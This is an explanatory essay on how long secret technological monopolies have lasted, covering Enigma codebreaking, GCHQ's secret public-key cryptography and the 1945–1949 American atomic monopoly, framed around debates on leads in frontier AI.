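# How Long Secret Technological Monopolies Have Lasted, from Codebreaking and the Atomic Bomb to Frontier AI

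## What a secret technological monopoly is and how its length is measured

A secret technological monopoly is a period in which one state, agency or company has a powerful technology that nobody else has, or that its targets do not know about. Several such periods since the 1930s are well documented. British codebreakers read German military messages during the Second World War while the German forces still trusted their ciphers. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In the Venona project, American codebreakers worked for decades on Soviet intelligence messages. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented the kind of cryptography that now protects online payments and kept it secret. The American air force flew aircraft that radar could barely detect.

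A secret technological monopoly has several correct lengths, depending on whether it is counted as ending when a rival obtains the technology, when the target discovers it, or when the public hears of it. These events may happen in different years, sometimes in different decades.

### Three measures of duration

The definitions involve three parties. The holder is the state, agency or company that has the technology first. A rival is anyone else trying to get it, and the target is whoever the holder uses it against. The rival and the target can be different countries. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs on Japan, but its most important rival was the Soviet Union.

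- *Sole possession* is the time from the holder's first working version to the first rival's working equivalent.
- *Concealment* is the time during which the targets do not know that the technology exists or works.
- *Public disclosure* is a date: the day on which the technology, or its existence, becomes publicly known.

Clifford Cocks of GCHQ wrote up a workable form of public-key cryptography (a way to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key) in November 1973, and researchers at MIT set out essentially the same method in April 1977. By these dates, which come from James Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, GCHQ alone had the method for less than three and a half years. The British work stayed secret until December 1997, according to the *Invention of Public-key Cryptography* proposal on ETHW, a wiki of engineering history, so the secrecy lasted about seven times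 as long as the lead.

The order was reversed for the atomic bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 ended concealment and brought public disclosure almost at once, but sole possession lasted another four years. The measures also affect one another, since the end of concealment can bring forward the end of sole possession. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the project's most important secrets. Until then, a government that started a bomb programme risked spending enormous sums and getting nothing. Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, and the Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately afterwards.

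Publication, however, does not by itself give rivals a technology. Ord describes several steps towards the bomb that appeared in prominent journals, including Soviet measurements of the materials that slow neutrons in a reactor and an American article on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The countries that still lacked these results, and would have gained most from them, seem not to have noticed. Soviet physicists took up the neptunium article three years late, after spies had alerted them to plutonium. Nick Bostrom (2017) argues more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even when the idea is free to all.

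The date of public disclosure mostly reflects the holder's policy, so it is a poor guide to how far ahead the holder was. Ellis, who had the original idea at GCHQ, explains that most scientists want to publish first because their work gains its value by spreading, while cryptographers get the most from theirs by telling adversaries as little as possible. Their employers normally release a secret only when keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. A monopoly that still benefits its holder is therefore likely to be missing from the historical record, and the known cases may understate how long such secrets can last.

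### Where the count starts and what counts as a match

Sole possession of a technology starts when someone has a working version, which can be long after the idea. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first American bombs. Ord divides this period into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. None of it counts toward the monopoly, because nobody had a bomb yet. Similarly, GCHQ had a proof that public-key cryptography was possible almost four years before it had a practical method.

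The end date is harder to fix because it depends on what counts as a match. One option is the rival's first successful test, which shows that the rival can make the technology and is enough for many political purposes. A second is a usable stockpile. A country that has tested its only bomb cannot fight a nuclear war, and building more depends more on industry than on design. In Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs, the Los Alamos laboratory accounts for 4 per cent and the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford for 80 per cent. The third option is equal performance in service. This suits aircraft, because a rival may fly a prototype years before its squadrons have anything as good as the holder's. Similarly, a rival's AI model may equal the leader's on a published test but do worse at real work.

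These choices can move the end of a monopoly by years. Sole possession, as defined above, ends with the first working equivalent. This is normally the earliest of the candidate dates, so it tends to give the shortest duration. Measuring how long the holder had a military advantage requires a later end date.

A lead that is still running poses a different problem, because it has no end date yet. People then describe it by saying that the follower is so many months behind, and that figure can mean two things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI development, separates them. Let *G₀* be the present gap in capability. The follower closes it partly through its own research, at a rate *a*, and partly through diffusion, meaning whatever reaches it from the leader, at a rate *δ* times the gap that remains. The *raw lead* is the gap divided by the follower's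 present speed:

raw lead = *G₀* / (*a* + *δG₀*)

The *catch-up time* is

*T\** = ln(1 + *δG₀*/*a*) / *δ*

which is how long the follower needs if the leader stands still. It is longer than the raw lead because a shrinking gap leaves less and less to copy, and the follower has to do more of the remaining work itself. In one worked case a raw lead of six months goes with a catch-up time of twelve. Cutting the follower's own research by a tenth, or cutting diffusion by a tenth, adds about 0.6 months to the twelve.

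If the leader keeps advancing and the gap stays constant, the follower keeps getting new material to copy. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after only the raw lead has passed, though the leader has moved on by then. This second situation is closer to sole possession, which historians would measure from one party's first version to the other's.

### How a monopoly ends

The historical cases ended, or could have ended, in seven ways:

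- Independent rediscovery: a second party finds the same thing without help or theft from the first.
- Espionage: a spy passes on the secret, or enough of it to save the rival years of work.
- Capture or exposure through use: the enemy gets hold of a specimen, or works out from its effects what the holder has.
- A change of practice by the target: the target replaces the cipher or routine on which the holder's method depended.
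- A countermeasure: the target finds a way to blunt the technology without possessing it.
- The holder's own disclosure: the holder publishes, sells or openly demonstrates what it has.
- The end of the conflict: the holder no longer has anyone to use the technology against.

How soon others rediscover a secret depends heavily on what is already public. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction, the process that makes an atomic bomb possible, in 1933 and kept it quiet. Lev Landau independently had the same idea in the Soviet Union in 1934. According to Ord, nobody else thought of it until news of fission spread in January 1939, when Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each arrived at it within about a week. Szilard's secret had lasted for years mainly because fission, which made the idea obvious, had not yet been discovered.

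A monopoly can also end through a combination of causes, such as espionage and independent research, which makes it hard to assign the case to one of them. In 1940 Soviet physicists calculated that a reactor with uranium and moderator in a uniform mixture would need enriched uranium. They could not make any, so reactors seemed out of reach. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. Knowing that a solution existed, the Soviet physicists considered other layouts and almost immediately found the right one, with the uranium in separate lumps spaced through the moderator.

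A *compromise* is any event through which a target or rival learns of the secret, whether by spying, a leak, a capture or inference. Inference can require little evidence, as when Soviet scientists concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals.

A monopoly can also lose its value while it is still secret and unmatched. For example, a target may make a codebreaker's method useless by routinely changing its ciphers, without ever suspecting that anyone was reading its messages.

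### Ciphers and keys

Three of the historical cases concern reading other people's messages, and a fourth concerns protecting them. A *cipher* is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one, called cipher text, and back again. It works on letters or other symbols, whereas a code works on meanings. In the example from the Alan Turing Institute's *Introduction to codes and ciphers*, the number 67 stands for the sentence "It's very cold today" only because the code book assigns it that meaning. A message can be put into code and then enciphered.

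According to a document declassified by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, a practical cipher has two parts. The general system is a set of rules that the correspondents agree on in advance and do not change. The *key* is a secret number, word or setting that they can change, and it controls how the rules apply to a particular message. If the rule is to move every letter forward in the alphabet, the key is the number of places to move it. A key of 3 turns ATTACK into DWWDFN.

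*Cryptanalysis* is reading enciphered messages, or weakening a cipher, without being given the key. NIST, the American standards institute, similarly defines it as defeating cryptographic protection "without an initial knowledge of the key". The alphabet cipher is trivial to break because there are only 25 shifts to try. A serious cipher has far too many keys to try them all, so the analyst has to find a flaw in the system or a mistake by the people who use it.

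How long a codebreaker can read messages also depends on which part of the cipher they have broken. A single key works until the target changes it, perhaps at midnight. A weakness in the general system lets the codebreaker recover key after key, for as long as the target keeps using the system and the mistakes continue.

### AI models and decisive strategic advantage

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Such a model consists largely of numbers, called *model weights*, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The weights fit in a computer file, and anyone who copies the file needs only suitable computers to run the model. A stolen bomb design was much less useful, because the thief still had to build the factories. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Releasing one is a far-reaching form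 of disclosure by the holder, since the public gets the working model itself. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warn that open models may help adversaries of the United States keep pace in some areas of AI research, and that the spread of these models is hard to track.

People who study AI ask how long technological monopolies last because some of them think even a short one could have far-reaching consequences. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*. He defines it, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in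 the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party might have to be safe from every present and future attack. The advantage belongs to an actor rather than a machine, so AI systems could outperform all of humanity combined without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage if many different parties controlled them.

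*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI would gain this kind of superiority. On this view, AI will eventually do most AI research, and from then on the party with the best AI will improve fastest, so even a small lead will keep growing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued the opposite, that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He made this argument in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, the leading projects in some historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Grace also proposed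 studying how large an innovative project can grow while remaining secret. She suggested cases including the Manhattan Project, Lockheed's Skunk Works, where engineers developed stealth aircraft, and the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park.

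## How Ultra read German ciphers without being noticed, 1932 to 1945

Ultra was the British code name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers. Much of it came from Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encrypt their radio messages. Polish mathematicians broke Enigma in December 1932, and the Allies were still reading it when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The codebreakers lost access several times in those twelve and a half years, most seriously in 1942, when they could not read the U-boats' messages for more than ten months. German officers repeatedly investigated the machine's security, but they never found out how the Allies were reading its messages.

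### How Enigma enciphered a letter

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps. When the operator pressed a key, a current ran through the machine and lit a lamp under a different letter, which the operator wrote down as cipher text. Wilcox (2024), in *Solving the Enigma*, a history published by the NSA, traces the path of the current:

1. The current passes through the plugboard, where cables swap some of the letters in pairs.
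2. It crosses three rotors from right to left. A rotor is a wheel with 26 contacts on each side and wires that connect them in a jumbled order, so each rotor changes the letter again.
3. At the left end it meets the reflector, which joins the 26 contacts in 13 pairs and sends the current back along a different wire.
4. It crosses the rotors again from left to right, passes through the plugboard a second time and lights a lamp.

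The right-hand rotor moves one place at every keystroke and occasionally moves the rotor next to it. This changes the connections between keyboard and lamps for each letter of the message, so pressing A twice might light G and then C. Analysts had broken older ciphers by counting how often each letter appeared, but this did not work against Enigma because all the letters appeared about equally often in the enciphered text.

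The machine and its wiring were the general system, and the way the operator set it up was the key. Operators followed a printed list that gave each day's rotors, their order, the setting of the movable ring on each rotor, and the letters to join on the plugboard. For each message, the operator then chose a starting position for the rotors. There are 60 ways to choose and order three rotors from a set of five, 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and about 150 trillion ways to connect ten plugboard cables. Multiplying these gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possibilities. Nobody could try them all, and the Germans trusted Enigma largely because of numbers like this.

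The reflector introduced a weakness, however. Let *P* stand for what the plugboard and rotors do to a letter on the way in, and *R* for what the reflector does. The return path applies the inverse, *P*⁻¹, so the machine turns a letter *x* into *P*⁻¹(*R*(*P*(*x*))). Because *R* swaps letters in pairs, applying the whole process twice gives *x* back, so the receiver could decipher a message by typing the ciphertext into a machine with the same settings. But *R* never leaves a letter unchanged, so Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself.

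### How a guessed phrase exposed the key

A *crib* was a stretch of message text that codebreakers could guess. German routine supplied many of them. In an example from O'Reilly's *Appendix I. Cribs, Menus, and Bombe Set-Up*, a weather station on the Bay of Biscay sent a message every morning at seven, and it always opened with the same words about the weather in the bay.

The codebreakers first had to find where in the cipher text the crib belonged. Suppose they expect the German word WETTER ("weather") somewhere in the ten letters QKBTXMAEJR. They slide the word along and reject every position in which a letter would stand for itself:

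```
cipher text    Q K B T X M A E J R
position 1     W E T T E R            T under T: impossible
position 2       W E T T E R          T under T: impossible
position 3         W E T T E R        no clash: possible
position 4           W E T T E R      E under E: impossible
position 5             W E T T E R    R under R: impossible
```

Only position 3 survives. In real cases, a short word rarely left only one position, because a wrong position passes the test with a probability of about (25/26)ⁿ for a crib of *n* letters. That is 79 per cent for six letters but only 14 per cent for fifty.

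To get from a placed crib to the key, the British built the bombe, an electrical machine that the mathematician Alan Turing designed and his colleague Gordon Welchman improved. It ran through the rotor settings and rejected those that contradicted the crib, without trying the plugboard connections one by one.

In the example, W has become B, E has become T, T has become X, and so on. Suppose that, at one rotor setting, a cable joins E to K. The current then enters the rotors as K. If the rotors and reflector turn K into S, a cable must join S to T, because T is the letter that lit up. The next letter of the crib, T, has to become X. The current now enters as S, and if the rotors and reflector turn S into K, a cable must join K to X. But K already has a cable to E, and a letter can have only one, so the supposition was false. If every possible partner for E fails in this way, the rotor setting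 is wrong.

The bombe made all these deductions at once by letting current flow along every connection that an assumption implied. At a wrong setting, the current normally reached all 26 wires of a test register, and the drums moved on. If it reached fewer, the machine stopped, and the operator noted the setting for a colleague to check. Welchman added a board of wires that applied the rule that plugboard swaps work both ways. According to Wilcox, this cut the number of settings to check from thousands to a few.

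### How the codebreakers gained, lost and regained access

The Polish cipher bureau bought a commercial Enigma after German radio messages became unreadable in 1928, but it did not help because the military version had different wiring and a plugboard. In 1932 the bureau hired three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. Rejewski set up equations for the rotor wiring, but they had too many unknowns to solve without the Enigma documents and keys that Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher agency, had sold to French intelligence. Rejewski also had to guess how the plugboard connected to the rotors, and he correctly guessed alphabetical order. British codebreakers were astonished to learn this because they had never tried anything so simple.

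The Poles then built copies of the machine and looked for ways to find each day's settings. German operators chose three letters as the setting for each message, say LER, and enciphered them twice, as LERLER, in case of bad reception. The repetition revealed a relation between the first and fourth enciphered letters, the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Rejewski designed a machine, the *bomba*, that searched for rotor positions consistent with such repetitions, and during 1938 it found solutions in two hours or less. Then the Germans added two rotors to the set of three. Rejewski worked out their wiring, but the bomba would have needed sixty linked Enigmas instead of six, more than the Polish bureau could manage.

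On 25 and 26 July 1939, with a German invasion approaching, the Poles showed the British and French their replicas and methods. Until then the Poles had kept the secret even from France, which had supplied the stolen documents. Turing saw that any method based on the doubled letters would fail as soon as the Germans changed their procedure, which they did in 1940, so he based his own machine on cribs.

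Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, began reading the main air force key early in 1940, and the first working bombe with both Turing's and Welchman's ideas arrived in August. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* says the air force key was read almost constantly until the end of the war. Other traffic was harder to read. In mid-November 1944, just after the army had changed its call signs, Bletchley Park was breaking 77 per cent of air force traffic but only 18 per cent of army traffic. A report for March 1944 covers more than 100,000 non-naval messages, and the codebreakers had solved the keys for just over half of them.

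The German navy used a set of eight Enigma rotors and enforced its procedures strictly. Bletchley Park made little progress against naval Enigma until the Royal Navy captured equipment. In May 1941 British sailors boarded the submarine *U-110* and removed an Enigma, code books and keys valid until the end of June. With these, Bletchley Park could read messages to the U-boats as quickly as the Germans did. According to Ratcliff, it read the navy's home waters key without a break from 1 August 1941.

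In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a machine with a fourth rotor. Bletchley Park already knew the rotor's wiring, because in December 1941 a U-boat had sent a message with four rotors by mistake and then repeated it with three. But the existing bombes handled only three rotors, and the navy had changed its codes at the same time. The U-boat traffic stayed unreadable until 13 December 1942.

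It is hard to say how many ships the Allies lost because of this. U-boats sank 216 ships off the American east coast between January and March 1942, but the attacks began before the fourth rotor came into use. American merchant ships were also sailing without escorts in front of brightly lit towns, and the German navy was reading the Allied convoy cipher.

Bletchley Park regained access through another capture. In October 1942 Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier of HMS *Petard* drowned inside the sinking *U-559* after handing out its code books. The books gave Bletchley Park cribs from weather reports. German weather stations on shore had only three-rotor machines, so U-boats put the fourth rotor in a neutral position when they sent these reports. Bletchley Park could find the three-rotor setting in the usual way, then try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor for the day's other messages. In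 March 1943 a new edition of the weather code book ended this method, and the codebreakers needed nine days and a second book from *U-559* to regain access. By the end of June only four-rotor bombes could find the settings. Britain had built some by then, and the American navy was producing its own in Dayton, Ohio.

### How the Allies protected the source

The Allies protected Ultra partly by limiting who knew about it. Special liaison units at field headquarters handed the intelligence to commanders and controlled its circulation. Reports often attributed the intelligence to "Boniface", a fictitious secret agent. In 1941 Britain was slow to give full details even to American codebreakers, and the women in Dayton who soldered wires for the bombes did not know what the machines were for.

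According to Ratcliff, a stricter rule allowed commanders to act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a radio bearing on a ship, could explain what they knew. If there was no such source, the British often created one by sending an aircraft over a convoy or a U-boat whose position they already knew, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed. After boarding *U-110*, the British worked hard to convince the survivors that the submarine had sunk before anyone could enter it, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, received word that the codes were safe.

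These rules meant passing up some opportunities, and the Allies did not always follow them. *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified NSA article by Meyer, describes what happened when they did not. The German navy noticed that Allied forces had appeared at every German rendezvous at sea between 3 and 11 August 1943. In March 1944 the Allies sank a submarine and a tanker at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without a convincing cover story. The sinkings set off what Meyer calls a cipher crisis, and the navy introduced separate settings for individual U-boats.

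### Why German inquiries kept clearing Enigma

German investigators had strong evidence that Enigma was insecure from the first months of the war. After the conquest of Poland in 1939, they captured Polish papers that contained deciphered German messages. They studied the machine and correctly identified the doubled message setting as a weakness. But they reasoned that exploiting it would take either a special deciphering machine or a very long operation with punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large. The machine they imagined was much like the bomba, which the Poles had been using in 1938. The army changed the procedure and raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten, and the inquiry ended.

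The captured Poles who talked could not correct the mistake, because they were officers who knew that the bureau had read Enigma but did not know how. The mathematicians who did know had escaped, or the Germans had failed to identify them. When two Polish officers confirmed the story in 1943 or 1944, the Germans concluded that someone had read some messages years earlier but that there was no current threat.

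When his submarines suddenly began to find fewer convoys in 1941, Dönitz asked whether the Allies had broken Enigma. The high command assured him that nobody could, and suggested that radio direction finding, air reconnaissance or a traitor was to blame. In August 1943 a German agent in the Navy Department in Washington, whom German military intelligence considered its best in the city, reported that the Allies were reading the operational orders to U-boats. The naval command left the question open but preferred to blame radar and treason. It later accepted that the enemy had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but believed this had been possible only because the enemy had captured or bought the keys.

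These explanations were reasonable, because direction finding did locate submarines, radar did help to sink them, and the British had captured keys. Each explanation accounted for part of what the Germans saw, so no single loss forced them to suspect Enigma. Thimbleby cites their trust in it as a case of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The organisation of German intelligence made the error harder to correct. According to Meyer, the navy apparently never heard about the Polish evidence, and the high command's cipher experts never heard about the report from Washington.

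Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff argues that they never seriously considered Enigma, their main cipher, as the source of their problems. Meyer thinks that by 1944 they were acting as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, though they still suspected betrayal. They spread their traffic over many keys, moved important orders to landlines and couriers, and forbade operators to send top secret material by Enigma. The senior German cryptographers who told Allied interrogators after the war that Enigma was unbreakable had reputations to defend, which is a reason to give more weight to what the Germans did during the war. However, on Meyer's own evidence the Germans did not understand the threat, since they moved their secrets to an enciphered teleprinter that they trusted completely but that the Allies were also reading.

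In 1944 the German navy finally told a lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma as an attacker would. Within a few months he showed that a crib of fifty letters was enough to recover the key. The navy ordered changes to the rotors, but they came too late to matter. A better rotor with adjustable notches had been ready for production since February 1943, but officials had put off a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. Meyer concludes that any of several improvements then under development could have ended Allied reading of Enigma, which "hung by a thread" for five and a half years.

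### Leaks that did not end the advantage

Ultra survived several good reports that could have exposed it, and Allied codebreaking against Japan survived similar leaks. In April 1941 the German embassy in Washington, citing what it called an absolutely reliable source, told Berlin that the Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic cipher, which they called Purple. Germany passed the warning to Tokyo, but Japan did not replace the cipher, and the Americans read it throughout the war. The messages included reports from Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. The American general George Marshall described these reports as "our main basis of information regarding Hitler's intentions in Europe".

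The next leak came on 7 June 1942, just after the battle of Midway, an island in the Pacific. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the American navy had known of the Japanese plan to attack, and it named the Japanese ships. The navy had learned of the plan from Japanese naval messages. Prados (2017) reconstructs the leak from grand jury records that stayed sealed for more than seventy years. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had sailed home on a navy transport with officers who handled a secret dispatch from Admiral Chester Nimitz, and he said that he had found a list of the ships on a desk. Navy analysts showed that his article repeated the dispatch's mistakes.

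President Roosevelt and the navy secretary wanted action, and the Justice Department took the case to a grand jury in August. But Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the fleet, refused to let intelligence officers testify, because a trial would keep the story in the news and give Japan more chances to notice it. The jurors never learned that the article had endangered a codebreaking operation and declined to indict anyone.

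The evidence that Japan missed the story is weaker than the evidence about the leak itself. War History Online's *A Chicago Tribune Reporter Revealed the US Had Cracked Japan's Naval Code* states as fact that Japan missed it. An FBI study found only that Japanese diplomats and businessmen, who left the United States on 18 June, had had some very limited access to American news. The Tribune story also never mentioned codebreaking, so a reader would have had to infer it from the level of detail.

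A warning therefore ended a codebreaking advantage only if the target believed it and accepted the disruption of changing its ciphers in the middle of a war. Even Dönitz could not alter his machines as much as he wished, because U-boats had to communicate with the rest of the navy. A vague report from a foreign government or a single agent was easy to dismiss. Physical proof was more effective. In 1942 the British Army captured a German radio interception company in North Africa, discovered how much the company had been reading, and changed all its own systems.

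John Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 while spying for the Soviet Union, and passed decrypts of German messages to Moscow. Britain was already sending the Soviet government some of this intelligence with its source disguised, but the decrypts revealed the source. Ultra survived the leak because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany and gained nothing by warning it. A Soviet agent did far more harm to later American work on Soviet ciphers, because Moscow itself was the target.

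### Codebreakers on both sides of the Atlantic battle

While Bletchley Park read the U-boats' messages, the German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the Allies used for convoys. In early 1943, Bletchley Park would locate a group of U-boats and the Allies would reroute a convoy. The B-Dienst would then read the new route and the Germans would move the U-boats, using orders that Bletchley Park could read in turn. Each side's advantage depended on the other not knowing that its cipher had been broken. Reading the enemy's messages evidently did not make either side quick to suspect that its own were being read.

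Reading Allied messages may even have made the Germans more confident that Enigma was secure. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the B-Dienst, argued in 1970 that if the Allies had been reading Enigma, signs of it would have appeared in the Allied messages his service deciphered. The argument failed because the Allies kept Ultra out of ordinary traffic. The British were somewhat better at recognizing that their own codes had been broken. When they found in 1942 and 1943 that the Germans were reading their naval codes, they replaced the codes, though reluctantly, according to Meyer.

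### Public silence until 1974

The secret lasted almost thirty years after the war. There is little good evidence for the popular explanation that other governments went on using Enigma or similar machines and Britain wanted to keep reading their messages. West Germany, the most obvious case, is evidence against it. Meyer records that the country did not bring Enigma back when it set up its own ciphers, and that its foreign ministry chose a much more secure machine.

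In 1967 a Polish book described the break, but former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking. Three years later Bonatz wrote that he had talked to many of his former enemies since the war, and that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. In 1974 F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*, and the British government admitted that it had read thousands of Enigma messages. According to Ratcliff, the German side changed its mind only then.

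## How the Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and about six weeks, from the first test explosion, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Gordin measures the monopoly between the same two tests in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Unlike the Ultra monopoly, it continued after secrecy ended, because the Soviet Union did not yet have the industry needed to make a bomb.

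### What was public and what the Americans guarded

A bomb needs a material whose nuclei split when neutrons hit them and release enough new neutrons to keep the process going. Uranium-235 is one such material, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it takes a great deal of work because it is chemically identical to the rest. Another is plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from the uranium because it is a different element.

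Much of the physics was in the journals before the war reached the Soviet Union. In Leningrad, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published calculations on chain reactions in uranium in 1939 and 1940. In a 1941 paper that went unpublished because of the German invasion, they estimated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They relied on an article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, according to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Peierls had wondered whether to publish the article, which also led him and Otto Frisch to write the memorandum that started British work on the bomb. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet researchers learned of American and German progress from a *New York Times* article in 1940.

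The American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, in August 1945, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected his scientists to talk once they went home, and he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted. The report covered reactors, plutonium production and uranium-235 separation, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb.

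Historians disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it was of little use, because spies had already supplied most of the information. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study based on Russian publications, credits the report with leading the Soviets to choose gaseous diffusion as their main method of separating uranium-235. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin describes it as a primer for the thousands of engineers whom the Soviet government drafted into the project. Gordin's account fits the way the Soviets handled their intelligence. Only the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, saw all of it, and he could show parts to just a few colleagues, whereas the published report could be given to everyone on the project.

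The first version of the report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. The Americans cut that sentence from the second version, but Soviet analysts compared the two line by line, noticed the cut and realised that the problem was important.

The Americans still guarded the details of their production methods, the extent of their uranium supplies and the design of the plutonium bomb. A uranium-235 bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of the metal into another. This method fails with plutonium from a reactor because some of its nuclei split spontaneously, and the stray neutrons set off the chain reaction before the pieces have come together. The scientists at Los Alamos solved this with *implosion*, surrounding a ball of plutonium with blocks of explosive, called lenses, shaped to direct the shock wave inwards.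 The mass needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density would cut it to a quarter. A small device at the centre, the initiator, releases neutrons at the right moment.

### The small wartime project

Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. That autumn a spy in London sent Moscow the findings of the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists advising the British government. The committee had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with most of the uranium-238 removed, would make a bomb, and that Britain could build one within a few years. Holloway and Ord identify the spy as John Cairncross, who later passed on decrypts from Bletchley Park, while Shamberg names the diplomat Donald Maclean. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation, and Stalin doubted that such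 a powerful bomb was possible. With the German army advancing on Moscow, they did not act on the report.

Stalin authorised a modest investigation in September 1942, and in February 1943 the government set up a project under Kurchatov. By April 1944 his Moscow laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. They were receiving far more intelligence than so few people could use. In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 reports on American research, including 55 on uranium chemistry and 29 on gaseous diffusion. A year later, according to Ord, he noted that the latest documents alone ran to about 3,000 pages.

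In May 1945, after Germany's surrender, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for the laboratory. Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the whole Soviet project was about the same size as, or smaller than, the German one, which had perhaps 1,000 people.

### The crash programme after Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee under Beria that could give orders to every ministry. The following January he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Holloway cites official figures showing that by 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

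Many of the people who worked on the Soviet bomb project had no choice. Most of the 45,000 people who built the plutonium works in the Urals in 1947 and 1948 were prisoners, and prisoners also dug ore in Central Asia. The New York Review of Books quotes Holloway's remark that "very few of these prisoners were set free". Scientists and managers got high pay and privileges but worked under threat. When the machinery at the main uranium separation plant kept failing, Beria gave the engineers three months to fix it and advised them to pack for prison.

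The first obstacle was a shortage of uranium. According to an article in Physics Today, the Soviet Union had no significant means of extracting uranium ore in June 1941 and had not located any promising deposits. The mines opened in Central Asia during the war were so primitive that donkeys and camels carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. In May 1945, Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin went to Germany and found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in the town of Neustadt. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this find saved them a year in building their first reactor.

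In 1946 Soviet prospectors discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Shamberg's figures show how much the programme came to depend on ore from outside the Soviet Union:

| Year | Central Asia (tonnes of uranium in concentrate) | Eastern Europe (tonnes of uranium in ore) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
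| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

German specialists helped turn the uranium into usable metal. About 300 German scientists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948. Nikolaus Riehl worked out how to produce pure uranium metal and received the country's highest civilian honour. Manfred von Ardenne and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz led groups near the Black Sea that studied ways of separating uranium-235. But the Germans had no part in designing the bomb, and on some problems the Soviet engineers were already ahead of them. Kikoin once invited several of them to the failing separation plant. After two days they told him they could not help and could only have dreamed of such a thing in Germany.

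Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It contained 45 tonnes of uranium and about 400 tonnes of graphite, which slows the neutrons so that they split more nuclei. This experimental reactor was meant to settle the design of a much larger one at the plutonium works. The production reactor reached full power on 22 June 1948 but soon broke down. Holloway says the problems closed it for a year, whereas Shamberg says the major repairs took place between January and March 1949. Shamberg's dates fit better with the bomb test that August.

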